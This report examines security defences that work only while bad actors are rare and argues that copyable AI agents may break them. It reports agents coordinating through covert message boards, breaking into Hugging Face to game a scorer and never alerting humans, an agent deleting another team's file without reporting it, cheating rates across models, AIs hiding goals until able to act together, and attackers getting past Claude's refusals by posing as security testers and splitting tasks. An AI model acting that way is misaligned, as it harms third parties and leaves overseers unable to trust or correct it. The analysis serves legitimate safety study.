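# Security that depends on bad actors being rare, and what copyable AI agents do to it

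## What it means for a defence to depend on rarity

A defence depends on rarity when it works only as long as few people try to defeat it. Many ordinary protections depend on rarity, including star ratings, the second signature on a company cheque, and ticket checks on a tram. This old weakness has mostly not mattered much. AI agents are programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks with little supervision. They may make the weakness matter more, because anyone who can run one agent can usually run many copies of it.

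Wikipedia, for example, lets anyone change most of its pages without an account, and changes go live at once. Administrators, volunteers elected by other editors, can lock a page against some or all editors. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 1% of English pages are locked at any time, though these drew about 15% of views in 2022. Policy generally forbids locking a page before trouble has started. The most common lock keeps out only accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits, so anyone willing to wait four days and make ten edits elsewhere can get past it.

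The other 99% of pages rely on people who watch the stream of changes and undo the bad ones. *HelloFresh* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models against the decisions of human editors, reports that users made around 7 million edits in January 2024 and that other users reverted 300,000 of them, about 4%. Some of those reverts undid honest mistakes, so the share of deliberate damage was even smaller. If there had been as many bad edits as there were unreverted ones, 6.7 million, editors would have had about 22 times as much work undoing them.

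It is hard to see who would have done it. According to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), the number of contributors to the English edition has stayed at about 40,000 since 2010, while its articles have grown from 1 million in 2006 to more than 7 million. Administrators have fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to slightly more than 800, or one for nearly 9,000 articles. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) found that almost two-thirds of the most active language editions are losing administrators, mainly because too few new ones come forward.

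ClueBot NG, one of Wikipedia's most active anti-vandalism programs, reverts bad edits automatically. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch, and Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these breakdowns as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. Bad edits took almost twice as long to revert, but editors and other tools eventually dealt with them. The defence still had spare capacity, so the breakdowns cannot show what happens once that capacity is gone.

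### A definition

In this report, a hostile actor is any person or agent that will act against the rules or interests a defence protects, with or without malice. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, which they used as a message board for tips on cheating in tests. Those agents count as hostile under this definition.

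A defence then depends on rarity if three things are true of it:

1. While the number of hostile actors stays below some threshold, losses stay small.
2. Above the threshold, losses rise sharply.
3. Nothing in the defence keeps the number below the threshold.

Some defences depend on the base rate, which is the share of hostile actors among all participants, rather than on the number of hostile actors. A thousand cheats would have little effect on an online poll with a million honest voters, but a large effect on one with two thousand.

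An invented example shows why the rise is sharp. Suppose the volunteers on a small wiki can undo 1,000 bad edits a day, and each vandal makes 20. The threshold is then fifty vandals. Forty vandals make 800 bad edits a day, which the volunteers clear by evening. Sixty make 1,200, so 200 are left over each day and 6,000 have built up after a month. Increasing the number of vandals by half therefore takes the damage that readers see from almost nothing to a backlog that grows for as long as the vandals continue.

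A defence can meet the third condition even if it acts against offenders, as most do. Wikipedia's administrators block vandals, for instance, but a block comes after the damage, takes up an administrator's time, and can often be evaded by returning under another name. Blocking removes hostile actors one by one, but how many turn up depends on matters outside the encyclopedia, such as how many people have both a grudge and the time to act on it. A defence that did control this number, say by letting in only people whom its owners had met and vouched for, would meet the first two conditions but fail the third. It would therefore not depend on rarity in this sense, though it might be of little use for an open encyclopedia.

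Depending on rarity can be reasonable. *Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on how societies respond to new threats, starts from the common complaint that most organisations have terrible computer security. Yet most of them come to little harm. The essay explains that attacks take a lot of labour and "there aren't that many competent bad actors out there", so most targets are not worth an attacker's time. Spending little on security is then a rational bet that attackers will stay rare, and so far it has mostly worked.

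Encryption, by contrast, does not depend on attackers being rare. Someone who encrypts a message with a sound modern cipher picks one of 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and "sound" means that an attacker can do no better than try the keys in turn. A million attackers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 10^16 years to try them all, nearly a million times the age of the universe. A thousand times as many attackers would need a thousandth of that time, which is still about 10^13 years. No number of attackers that could exist would be enough. If the cipher has a mathematical flaw, however, a single person who knows the flaw can break it.

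Relying on a secret design is a different weakness from relying on rarity, though the two are easy to confuse. A spare key under a flowerpot stops protecting a house once one thief learns where it is, even if everyone else on the street is honest. Wikipedia relies on rarity. Its rules are public and any schoolchild can work out how to vandalise a page, but this does limited harm because so few of them bother.

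### Four forms

A defence can depend on rarity in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some defences rely on people or programs that check what comes in but have a *limited capacity to review*. A teacher who reads thirty essays closely will probably notice the copied one, but will not notice it among three thousand. Wikipedia's patrols have the same limit.

Other defences depend on *counting identities*, with each account getting one voice. A restaurant's star rating averages the scores that accounts submit, so a rival who opens two hundred accounts counts as much as two hundred diners. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor poses as many by creating many identities. Wikipedia's process for choosing administrators is similar, since a candidate typically needs the support of around two-thirds of those who take part.

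A defence can also depend on *independence between checkers*. A bank that requires two employees to open the vault relies on a dishonest employee being unlikely to be paired with another. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an office example, in which only a few staff members may see especially sensitive information, and only with other employees' approval. A second approver adds little if whatever corrupts or deceives the first will do the same to the second.

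The last form is *detection or punishment sized for few offenders*. Tram inspectors check a small fraction of passengers, and the threat of a fine is enough to deter fare dodging as long as most people would have paid anyway. If half the passengers stopped paying, the inspectors could not write fines fast enough to deter them.

### Weights, copies and dispositions

An AI agent is a trained model combined with software that lets it act. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) mentions browsing agents, which navigate the open web, and coding agents, which work in developers' programming environments. An agent can do many of the things a person can do through a browser, such as opening an account, posting a review or editing an encyclopedia.

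The model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good. Training is the expensive part. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million in computing costs for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that is primitive by present standards. But the trained model is a file, and the developer or anyone else who gets hold of it can copy it onto as many machines as they like. Meta's Llama model leaked onto the internet one week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

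An instance, or copy, is one running agent among many that use the same weights. Instances may have different instructions and tools, so one may be booking flights while another repairs a database. Starting another instance doesn't require repeating the training. The operator loads the weights on another chip, or opens another session on a chip that already holds them, and pays for the computing time. A customer who rents access over the internet can open more sessions without having the weights. The supply of chips limits the number of instances, and running many of them costs money, but each additional copy costs about the same to run and is as skilled as the first.

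By contrast, a firm that employs people and wants a second engineer has to find one, persuade her to join and teach her the job, and she will have her own character.

That difference matters because of dispositions, which are what an agent tends to do in a given kind of situation. If an agent can't complete a task honestly, it may tend to stop and say so, or it may tend to fake the result. A disposition need not involve a plan or a wish, and it can be a matter of odds. An agent that fakes results one time in fifty has a weak disposition to do so. Instructions can strengthen or weaken a disposition, but much of it comes from the weights, which copying duplicates. An employer who finds one of a hundred instances of a model dishonest therefore learns a good deal about all of them, whereas finding one dishonest person among a hundred in the same post reveals rather little about the other ninety-nine.

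### The argument

The worry about copied agents comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Many defences depend on rarity.
2. What keeps hostile people few does not bind copied agents.
3. Copies of one model behave alike.
4. Defenders cannot adapt, or copy agents of their own, fast enough to offset this.
5. Therefore such defences can fail suddenly and together.

The first premise claims only that many defences depend on rarity and that some of them guard valuable things. It is compatible with many other defences, like the cipher, working just as well when bad actors are common.

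The second concerns whatever holds down the number of hostile people, such as scruples, lack of time and fear of getting caught. These restraints work on people one at a time. If one person, or one fault in training, can put a thousand agents to work, then a thousand hostile actors can appear without these restraints failing in a thousand people. After an investigation into OpenAI agents that had tried to edit its pages without approval, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which its volunteers then have to detect and undo, as Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

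The second premise alone implies that there may be very many agents, and so perhaps many hostile ones, but not that the base rate changes. A million agents with a million different characters might resemble the people of a large town, mostly decent with a few crooks. Under the third premise, however, copies behave alike, so a bad disposition in one widely used model is present wherever that model works. The number of hostile actors can then jump from a handful to thousands, without a gradual rise that somebody might have noticed and met by hiring more reviewers. This is why defences could fail "suddenly". They could also fail "together", because one model may be writing reviews on one site, checking code for a second firm and approving payments at a third. The defences of all three could give way in the same week, even if the organisations have nothing else in common.

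The fourth premise is that defenders respond too slowly, even if they aren't helpless. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation to AI as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, without changing the capability or the spread. They sort the ways of doing this by when they take effect: making harmful use harder or more costly, stopping it from doing its first damage, or limiting what follows from that damage. Defenders can also copy agents. An encyclopedia, for example, could use them to patrol its pages. The premise therefore has to hold both that new rules arrive too late and that defenders' agents multiply more slowly than hostile ones. If either were false, a defence might weaken for a while and then recover.

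Opinion is most openly divided on this point. *Always Account for Adaptation* largely sides with defenders. It argues that most people have put so little into security that they could improve it a good deal at low cost, and would do so once the threat became serious. The essay makes one large exception, for AI capabilities that are secret, concentrated in few hands and very quick to develop, and adds that these three conditions tend to occur together. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) is less hopeful about software security. The draft acknowledges some progress in using AI to secure software, but holds that the present situation favours attackers and "may continue to do so for some time."

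## Why hostile people are few, and what copying changes

The argument's second premise is that whatever keeps hostile people few does not restrain copied agents. At least five things keep hostile people few. Most people do not want to do serious harm, and those who do often lack the skill. Attacks take work, offenders risk punishment, and the largest crimes need accomplices, who may refuse or talk. Copying agents does not change what people want, but it greatly reduces the effort an attack takes, so each restraint must be examined separately.

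### How few there are

The best figures come from criminal records. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, linked Swedish national registers to count violent crime convictions from 1973 to 2004 among all 2,393,765 people born between 1958 and 1980. About 24,000 people, 1% of the group, accounted for 63% of the convictions. The real concentration could be lower, because convictions leave out crimes that nobody reported or solved, and the police may watch known offenders more closely.

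Figures for online misconduct are much poorer. Other users reverted 4% of Wikipedia edits in January 2024, but that is a share of edits, not of people. A base rate for marketplace fraud is even harder to estimate, because a marketplace can count only the fraud it notices and one cheat may run dozens of seller accounts. For internet crime in general, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) uses a deliberately high guess of two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers at the time. Even then, the world's two billion internet users would have outnumbered attackers a thousand to one.

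### Will and skill

Copying agents doesn't change people's scruples, but it makes those scruples less effective at limiting the number of attackers, because one unscrupulous person can start a thousand agents. Sometimes there may be no hostile person behind the agents at all. Presumably nobody at OpenAI, for example, wanted its agents to do what they did to the German wiki.

Even if nearly everyone is decent, a large population will contain a few people who want to do something terrible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls the extreme cases "the apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in ten million would blow up a city given the chance, a town of 10,000 would have about one chance in a thousand of containing such a person, but a world of eight billion would contain about 800.

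Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would be lost, although hardly anyone would want to destroy one. In the real world, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Cities have therefore been safe from the residual because its members lack the means to destroy them. Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. That would be worth doing, but halving the invented rate above would still leave 400 people.

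Copied agents matter more when would-be attackers lack knowledge or skill than when they lack rare materials such as plutonium. The agents don't supply those materials, so the main obstacle to harms that need them remains.

Few people have both the skill and the desire to break into a company network. If one person in a thousand has the skill, one in a thousand has the desire, and the two traits are unrelated, only one in a million has both. Once anyone can rent the skill, that rises to one in a thousand, so there are a thousand times as many capable attackers even though no more people want to attack. This is an upper limit, since many people who would like to break in would still not bother.

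There is evidence of movement in this direction. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes hacking campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It warns that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so they show what some individuals can now do, but they are weak evidence of how many are doing it.

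In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse over the year to March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly the ability to organise AI systems into a working operation, rather than in technical skill. Orchestration is still a skill, but it may be easier to acquire, and attackers can download ready-made frameworks that do much of it. For attacks carried out through a computer, copying has therefore made the need for skill a much weaker restraint on attackers, but has not quite removed it.

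### What an attack costs

Copying has its largest effect on labour, and the best account of why labour mattered comes from a puzzle about passwords. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cite a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked in a year below 5%. That low rate is hard to explain if a person is only as secure as their weakest password.

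Florêncio and Herley's answer is that an internet criminal attacks a crowd, and needs to make money on the crowd as a whole. Their formula for the expected profit from attacking N users is, in slightly simplified notation:

profit = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p is the chance that a given user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N users. An easy victim adds to the sum, but the attacker also has to pay to attack everyone else, because there is no cheap way to tell in advance who the easy victims are.

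Someone who protects a $100 bank account with her dog's name can escape theft because too few other people are careless in the same way. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of customers do this, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of customers, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these gives one usable account per million customers, so the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per customer attacked. If a hundred criminals have the same idea and share the takings, each one's average gain falls to a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer.

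Her safety depends on C(N), and agents change C(N). Suppose breaking into a certain kind of account yields $20 and takes two hours of skilled work, worth $50 in total. Even a thief who never failed would lose $30 each time, so thieves leave these accounts alone. Now suppose an agent can do the same job for $1 of computing, and the owners protect their accounts just as before. The thief makes $19 on each success, and the attack pays as long as more than one attempt in twenty works.

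Copying also saves the thief time. One person would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to attempt ten thousand such accounts. Ten thousand copies of an agent could attempt them all in an afternoon for $10,000.

Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, such as spam, whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, from attacks that cost roughly the same again for each new target. Agents make the second kind cheaper per target, but the total cost still grows with the number of targets. In the example, attacking twice as many accounts still takes twice as much computing. The lower price makes it worth attacking every target whose expected yield lies between the old price and the new one. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley concluded that only a tiny fraction of users would ever see an attack that takes effort per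 person, but that conclusion assumed the effort was human.

Some targets are worth too little to attack even at the lower cost that copyable agents make possible. Slides by Roitzsch (2010), *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, summarise a calculation from Herley's work in which tailoring an attack to each recipient raises its yield 4.5 times, but pays only if it adds less than $0.00002 per recipient. An agent that spent one cent of computing on each message would exceed that limit by a factor of 500.

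Labour also limits which weaknesses attackers bother to use. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) note that attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Their explanation is that writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work up front, however many systems it is then used against. An attacker who has done that work will keep using the same exploit until too many victims have patched their systems. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers rarely write a second exploit for a software version they can already attack. Data on two million attack signatures from the security firm Symantec supported its predictions. The other 49,900 flaws were mostly safe to ignore because exploiting them was too much work, which is no longer a barrier when skilled labour is cheap.

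### The GTG-1002 campaign

Reports of real attacks now allow a rough check on how much labour agents save. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

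Human operators chose the targets. Instances of Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, mostly with freely available hacking tools. The operators approved the main stages, such as moving from scouting the networks to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

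These figures compare machine time with human time in the same operation. They don't include how long a human team would have needed, so we can't use them to calculate the exact time saved. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, an operator who is needed for ten minutes every few hours can run many intrusions at once.

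GTG-1002 is weaker evidence about who can attack, because this state-sponsored group already had the will and the money, and probably the skill. The 2026 report is more relevant to that question because it found criminals and lone individuals working the same way. One criminal group, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

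Together, these cases support the second premise well as far as labour goes. Copying removes much of the human time that used to limit how many attacks one person could make, though an attack still takes some resources.

### Punishment

Fear of punishment deters people who have something to lose. An AI agent has no savings or liberty, and it is unclear whether the prospect of being shut down would deter it. If a fault in training makes an agent misbehave in a way its principal neither wanted nor foresaw, the threat of punishment deters no one beforehand, although a court might still make the principal pay afterwards.

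A person who sets agents to work can still go to prison. Copying might even help the police, since one arrest could stop a thousand agents instead of a single human offender. Using AI also doesn't make people careful. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report, who used ten cloud machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets, exposed the address of one of their own servers.

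The threat of punishment already did less to deter attacks across the internet. Florêncio and Herley treat the risk of arrest as negligible and costs as the main limit. Copying therefore leaves the threat of punishment for principals about the same as before, strong in an office and weak across borders. How much punishment a growing number of offenders would require is a separate question, best discussed with the defences that rely on punishment.

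### Accomplices

Some harms are too large for one person to carry out, so the people whose help is needed have a chance to stop them. Suppose a fraud needs twenty employees, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If agents can replace seventeen of them, only three people have to go along, and the chance rises to about 73%.

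*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to seizures of power. People who want to seize a state have needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow put tanks on the streets, but elite troops declined to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need their consent. The paper warns especially about systems built to be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.

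No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people involved, including those who use force, and that will obey. Models can be trained to refuse, as Claude was, but GTG-1002's operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless by itself, and each instance of Claude saw only its own piece. A human hacker on a months-long job might have worked out what it was for and gone to the police.

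But Anthropic, which ran the model, could see more. It eventually detected the sustained activity and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. An attacker who rents agents therefore faces one possible informer instead of twenty. An attacker who runs a copied model on their own machines avoids even that risk. Copying weakens the restraint that comes from needing accomplices for harms done through computers, and could remove it if agents became both capable enough and reliably obedient to whoever ran them.

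### Spam, computing costs and ordinary users

People have automated attacks for decades, and the internet still works. One spam campaign that Florêncio and Herley mention reached 350 million users. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one person's control, gave criminals something like copied agents long before language models. If easy copying were enough to overwhelm defences, it should have done so by now.

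It didn't, partly because sending messages was never the hard part of the business. Herley cites an estimate that the owners of a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned only $2.7 million from it. Stealing bank passwords was also easy, but getting the money out usually required money mules, people who accept a transfer from the victim's account and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule could receive one or two transfers before the bank began reversing them. Because mules were scarce, stealing more passwords mostly lowered the value of each one.

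This is a good reason to expect that agents will disappoint many thieves. But it doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money, or who can do harm without turning anything into cash. A vandal can deface an encyclopedia without a money mule, and a spy only needs to copy the files. Florêncio and Herley's model explicitly excludes attackers with motives such as revenge or curiosity.

Spam was also easy to notice because millions of people received much the same message, and email providers built filters designed for large volumes of it. Email survived largely because it stopped depending on spammers being rare. This suggests that defenders can adapt given time, but it is little help to a site that still relies on a few volunteers.

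Computing also costs money. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and points out that if any attack were really free, spam would crowd out all other traffic. As long as agents cost something, that cost still limits attackers, even though it is lower. But the attacker may not be the one paying. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole a victim's key to a paid AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

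A low share of hostile principals doesn't guarantee a low share of hostile agents, because one principal can run many agents. This weakens the last objection, which is that most agents work for ordinary principals who want their flights booked and their code repaired. The 832 banned accounts look like very few for a widely used service, though they include only the users Anthropic caught. If 100 of a million principals are hostile (0.01%), and each runs a thousand agents while each honest principal runs one, hostile agents make up about 9% of the total. If honest principals run ten each, the share falls to about 1%, still about a hundred times the share of principals who are hostile.

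So the second premise holds for computer-based attacks that mainly needed skilled labour, but is much weaker for attacks that need rare materials or a way to launder money. The calculation also assumes that an agent is honest if the person it works for is honest. If the fault is in the model's weights, an agent can turn hostile while working for someone who only asked it to book a flight.

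## How far copies of one agent behave alike

If only one agent turns hostile while booking a flight, it does little damage. Whether thousands of others turn hostile on the same day depends on the argument's third premise, that copies of one model behave alike. This premise is vague, because "alike" could refer to the agents' weights, dispositions or actions.

### From weights to actions

Copies have the same weights by definition. That makes them more likely to share dispositions and to take the same action on a given occasion, but it guarantees neither.

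Different instructions can give copies different tendencies. Suppose two companies rent the same model to prepare accounts. One tells its agents to report any figure they can't find, and the other tells them never to hand in an incomplete form. The second company's agents will probably invent more figures.

Copies with the same instructions can still act differently by chance. A language model usually writes by giving each possible next piece of text a probability and then drawing one at random. Two copies may therefore begin with different words, which can lead to different plans. Copies can also act differently because their circumstances differ. For example, an agent that always finds the figures it needs has no reason to make one up.

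Models with different weights can still have the same dispositions. If two developers train their models in similar ways, both models may pick up the same fault, just as two drivers taught by the same careless instructor may both forget to check their mirrors.

### Shared rate and shared trigger

Suppose a million copies of a model each do one task a day, and over the years 0.8% of those tasks end in misconduct. That average can arise in two very different ways.

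With a shared rate, each copy misbehaves with the same probability, independently of the others. The copies then commit about 8,000 bad acts a day. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.992, or about 89, so the daily count is almost always between 7,700 and 8,300.

A shared trigger is one event or input that makes many copies misbehave together. Suppose the trigger is present on 0.8% of days, about three days a year, and affects every copy. Then there are a million bad acts on each of those days and none on the rest. The long-run average is still 8,000 a day.

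A review team that can handle 10,000 bad acts a day could keep up with the shared rate indefinitely. Under the shared trigger, the same team would have nothing to do for months, then face a hundred times as many bad acts in a day as it can handle. It might get no warning, since a three-month trial would have about an even chance of containing no bad day.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the two. Let N be the number of copies, p the chance that a given copy misbehaves on a given day, and ρ the correlation between any two copies, which is 0 if they misbehave separately and 1 if they always do so together. The variance of the daily total is then:

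variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Because ρ is multiplied by nearly a million here, even a tiny correlation greatly increases the standard deviation. If ρ is 0.01, it rises from 89 to about 8,900, which is more than the daily average. Someone watching two of these agents side by side would hardly notice the correlation. The third premise therefore doesn't require copies to act in unison.

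The argument that defences can fail suddenly and together relies mainly on shared triggers. A shared rate can also defeat a defence. For example, volunteers who can undo 1,000 bad edits a day couldn't keep up with 8,000. But if people adopted the agents gradually, the volunteers would at least see the number rising.

### Hubinger and Shah

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the similarity would extend well beyond copies of one model. He expected the goals of the advanced AIs in use at any one time to match people's intentions about equally well.

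His reasons were largely economic. Training the first advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its developer could afford many copies and would have little reason to train a new system for each job. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or rent that system than to build a rival. A few, such as a government that didn't want to depend on another country's AI, would build one anyway. But they would imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.

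Hubinger also expected this similarity to last, because developers would build later systems by modifying earlier ones or using them to help. More reckless developers would eventually be able to afford such systems too, but he thought they would by then be too far behind the leaders to pose the greatest dangers.

If he was right, well-aligned AIs would rarely be around to restrain badly aligned ones. There might also be no early failure to serve as a warning, because badly aligned systems that could coordinate would have reason to wait until they could all act at once.

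Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that these reasons show only that developers will use similar algorithms. Similar algorithms need not produce similar alignment, because developers also fine-tune their models, training them further on examples of a particular kind of work. People were already fine-tuning GPT-3 differently for different tasks. Shah advised always specifying how systems are supposed to be alike. He expected AIs to end up alike in alignment anyway, because people would put in the effort to align them.

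Hubinger answered that he thought fine-tuning matters less once a model is general enough to do any of the jobs, because it then mostly selects which job the model does and leaves its goals unchanged. The disagreement therefore depends on whether fine-tuning can change a model's goals.

They also disagreed about how likely we are to get warnings. Shah pointed out that people are very similar, yet we often catch someone in a lie long before anyone manages a perfect deception. He expected some AIs to attempt deception badly and get caught. Hubinger thought a coordinated attempt would be harder to bungle.

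### How often models cheat

Test results from 2026 allow a check of part of this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December, includes a test that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

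Faisal reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, so models in use at the same time can have very different dispositions. Models from the same developer can also differ, as one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as another. These results support Shah's caution about what similar methods imply, but they don't show whether fine-tuning caused the differences.

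Hubinger's view also gets some support. None of the 20 models scored zero, so similar training seems to have left some version of the same fault in all of them. Also, his main concern was AIs that hide bad goals until it is safe to act, and such a model might do very well on a test for cheating.

The same results show that copies of one model don't all act alike. Astra's cheating rate averaged 0.8% across the 25 scenarios, so even if all its cheating happened in one scenario, it cheated in about 20% of the runs there, though every run used the same weights. Gray Swan tested scenarios in more than one version, so differences in the task may partly explain why Astra cheated in some runs and not others.

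Fable's 4.1% average is harder to interpret because it fits two patterns equally well. Its rates across the 25 scenarios add up to just over 100%, so it could be cheating occasionally in every scenario, or every time in one and almost never in the other 24. In the first case, the public would face something like a shared rate. In the second, anything that put many copies into that one scenario at once would be a shared trigger.

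Copies of one model also acted differently in tests of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 60 of 475 runs, about one in eight. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. In the same month, a far higher share of agents misbehaved in an incident that involved some copies of Sol.

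### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

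OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program by using one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40% of the practice programs couldn't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on these programs began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board over five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

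Many of the agents were trying to get a passing score on an impossible task. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check.

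On July 11 one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 active in that period. In all, about 700 agents took part.

Almost all the agents that were on the board during the attack joined it, but they were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. Most agents with impossible tasks probably never used the board. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one, and the 1,200 on the board could be no more than a fifth of those.

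### What the agents wrote about it

The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring the company's systems with stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset, but another agent vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the email was never sent.

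No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. A search found only three to six that considered it, and they said, for example, that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating the group carrying out the attack as a suitable authority.

Several agents also spoiled their own chances on the test to carry out experiments that could help only the others. Others hesitated, and one that tried to postpone such an experiment gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Some agents became organisers, and one sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ignored requests to wait and overwrote each other's work. The agents evidently behaved differently despite having the same weights, but most still ended up working towards the same forbidden goal.

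Some of the similarity can't come from imitation. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. An even older board had disappeared on July 6, when OpenAI replaced the software store, and within two days agents were leaving messages in the new store. Later, two agents seem to have thought of personal mailboxes independently.

Such repeated inventions are better evidence of a common disposition than the number of attackers is. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised boards in training from May, so training may have strengthened the habit. OpenAI agents also used the German programming wiki as a board. The tendency is not confined to one developer. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, AISI reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate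 across separate test runs.

### How much the incident proves

The 90% figure comes from an unusual group, so it supports the third premise less strongly than it appears to. Most of the agents on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson suggests that they may have been easier to influence than other agents because the board gave them an excuse for what they were already doing. To estimate how often an ordinary copy would join, researchers would have to put copies on the board at random, including some whose tasks were going well.

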